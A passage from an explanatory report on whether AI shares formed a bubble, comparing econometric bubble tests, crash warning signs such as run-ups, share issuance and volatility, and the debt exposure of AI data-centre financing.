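They found that the standard test labelled too many AI shares as explosive. Using their own test, they still found explosive periods in many companies' shares, with the strongest recent evidence for Alphabet and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. They dated an explosive period in Nvidia's shares from January to August 2024. Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, and were at about $207 a year later, so an explosive period can end without a crash.

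Chen and colleagues object to the test for a different reason, that a useful new technology can make prices explosive without any bubble. If investors learn that AI will raise dividends by 20% in ten years, prices rise by about 15% now, using the study's discount factor for American shares of 0.97 a year. That increase then grows by about 3% a year until it reaches 20%. A bubble in the same model must grow at the same rate, so a test that uses only prices cannot tell the two apart. When Chen and colleagues simulated markets with a technology boom and no bubble, the standard test wrongly found a bubble in 93% of cases using prices and 100% using prices relative to dividends, when it should have done so in 5%.

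To correct for this, they estimate how prices moved with productivity, information technology investment and patents before the boom, subtract the part these explain, and test what is left. For the dotcom boom, this removed the 1996 signal but left one from December 1999 to March 2000. For AI shares from 2020 to 2025, it left no signal in the index but did leave signals for Tesla and Apple.

The dotcom result is the more convincing of the two. A bubble helps companies raise money, which pays for more computers and research, so subtracting investment and patents can also subtract part of the bubble. A signal that remains is therefore strong evidence of a bubble, but the absence of one is only weak evidence against it, as Chen and colleagues say. The problem is especially serious for AI, because sceptics think the investment in data centres is itself excessive. Chen and colleagues also found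 that the relationship between prices and the three measures was not stable over time, and their data end in 2025, before the chip index doubled in six months.

In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) review the evidence and propose a framework combining valuation, price tests, sentiment, share issuance and the payback on capital spending, but run no new test. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the most risk in private AI developers with very high valuations, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, and think revenue and high margins substantially support the largest public suppliers. Public chip shares have since fallen heavily. The fall doesn't show that these companies' profits weren't real, but the profits did not prevent large losses for shareholders.

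The disagreement is mostly about which prices count as normal. Sarkar and Wells compare prices with a random walk whose volatility can change, while Chen and colleagues compare them with the prices a productive technology would justify. The second comparison is closer to what people mean by a bubble, but it depends on a measure of the technology's value that the boom can inflate. The studies also cover different prices, and a market index can look normal when Alphabet's share price does not. None of the studies predicted the fall that began in June.

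### Run-up, issuance, volatility and debt

The signs Greenwood and colleagues found before past industry crashes are a clearer warning. The chip index was at about 5,500 in both June 2024 and June 2025, so almost all of its two-year rise came in the second year. The table compares the index with the averages for American industries. The last row covers the whole market, and its 2026 figure comes from *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom, strategist says* (2026).

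| Sign | Run-ups that crashed | Run-ups that didn't | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year rise | 172% | not given | about 166% |
| Points of that rise in the second year | 123 | 91 | about 166 |
| Market price relative to ten-year earnings | 25 | 19 | above 40 |

The chip index had risen about 130 percentage points more than the S&P 500. About three-quarters of the 21 American industries with run-ups that large later crashed, as did about half of those abroad. By this measure a crash was more likely than not, and the alarm probably came within weeks of the peak.

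The alarm might have come much earlier on a different index. The chip index limits the weight of its largest members, while Greenwood and colleagues weighted companies by their full size, which would have given Nvidia far more influence. Nvidia's eightfold rise by late 2024 could then have set off a false alarm about two years before the peak.

Share issuance points the same way but is harder to measure. In June 2026 Alphabet raised nearly $85 billion by selling shares, and the rocket company SpaceX first sold shares to the public. In 2000, companies' sales of internet shares peaked shortly before prices did. But Alphabet was worth about $3.7 trillion in March, so it sold shares worth little more than 2% of its value, well short of the 5% that Greenwood and colleagues required of an established firm. Companies can therefore raise a record amount of money without counting as issuers under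 that threshold.

Volatility is the least useful of the four signals here. Before past crashes, it rose during the run-up in prices, but the chip index's falls of 12.3% on 5 November and 10.7% on 20 November came months after its peak. Even on 5 November, volatility was short of the extremes that have marked past market bottoms, according to analysts cited in Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

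How much damage a crash would do depends partly on debt. The price of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, reached a record on 5 November. Perkins estimates that AI companies will issue about $700 billion of bonds in 2027 and that $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion of the industry's obligations do not appear as debt in its accounts. In one example he gives, Meta sold 80% of a $30 billion data centre project in Louisiana to an investment firm, and the joint venture that owns it borrowed $27 billion. Meta guaranteed the debt by promising to rent the building for 20 years, but because the promise is split into five four-year leases, only a small part of it appears on Meta's balance sheet.

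Perkins expects lenders to lose $125 billion to $190 billion, about 0.4% to 0.6% of a year's American output. Holders of telecommunications bonds lost the equivalent of about 0.4% of output in 2002. He forecasts a mild recession, with output about two percentage points lower. Redwood expects slower growth but no major downturn, because she thinks AI investment will fall by only about 10% in 2028. Aberdeen Investments does not expect the bubble to burst, but thinks a burst would cause a recession like the one in 2001. These forecasters disagree about whether and when AI shares will crash, but most agree that a crash would not cause a crisis like that of 2008.
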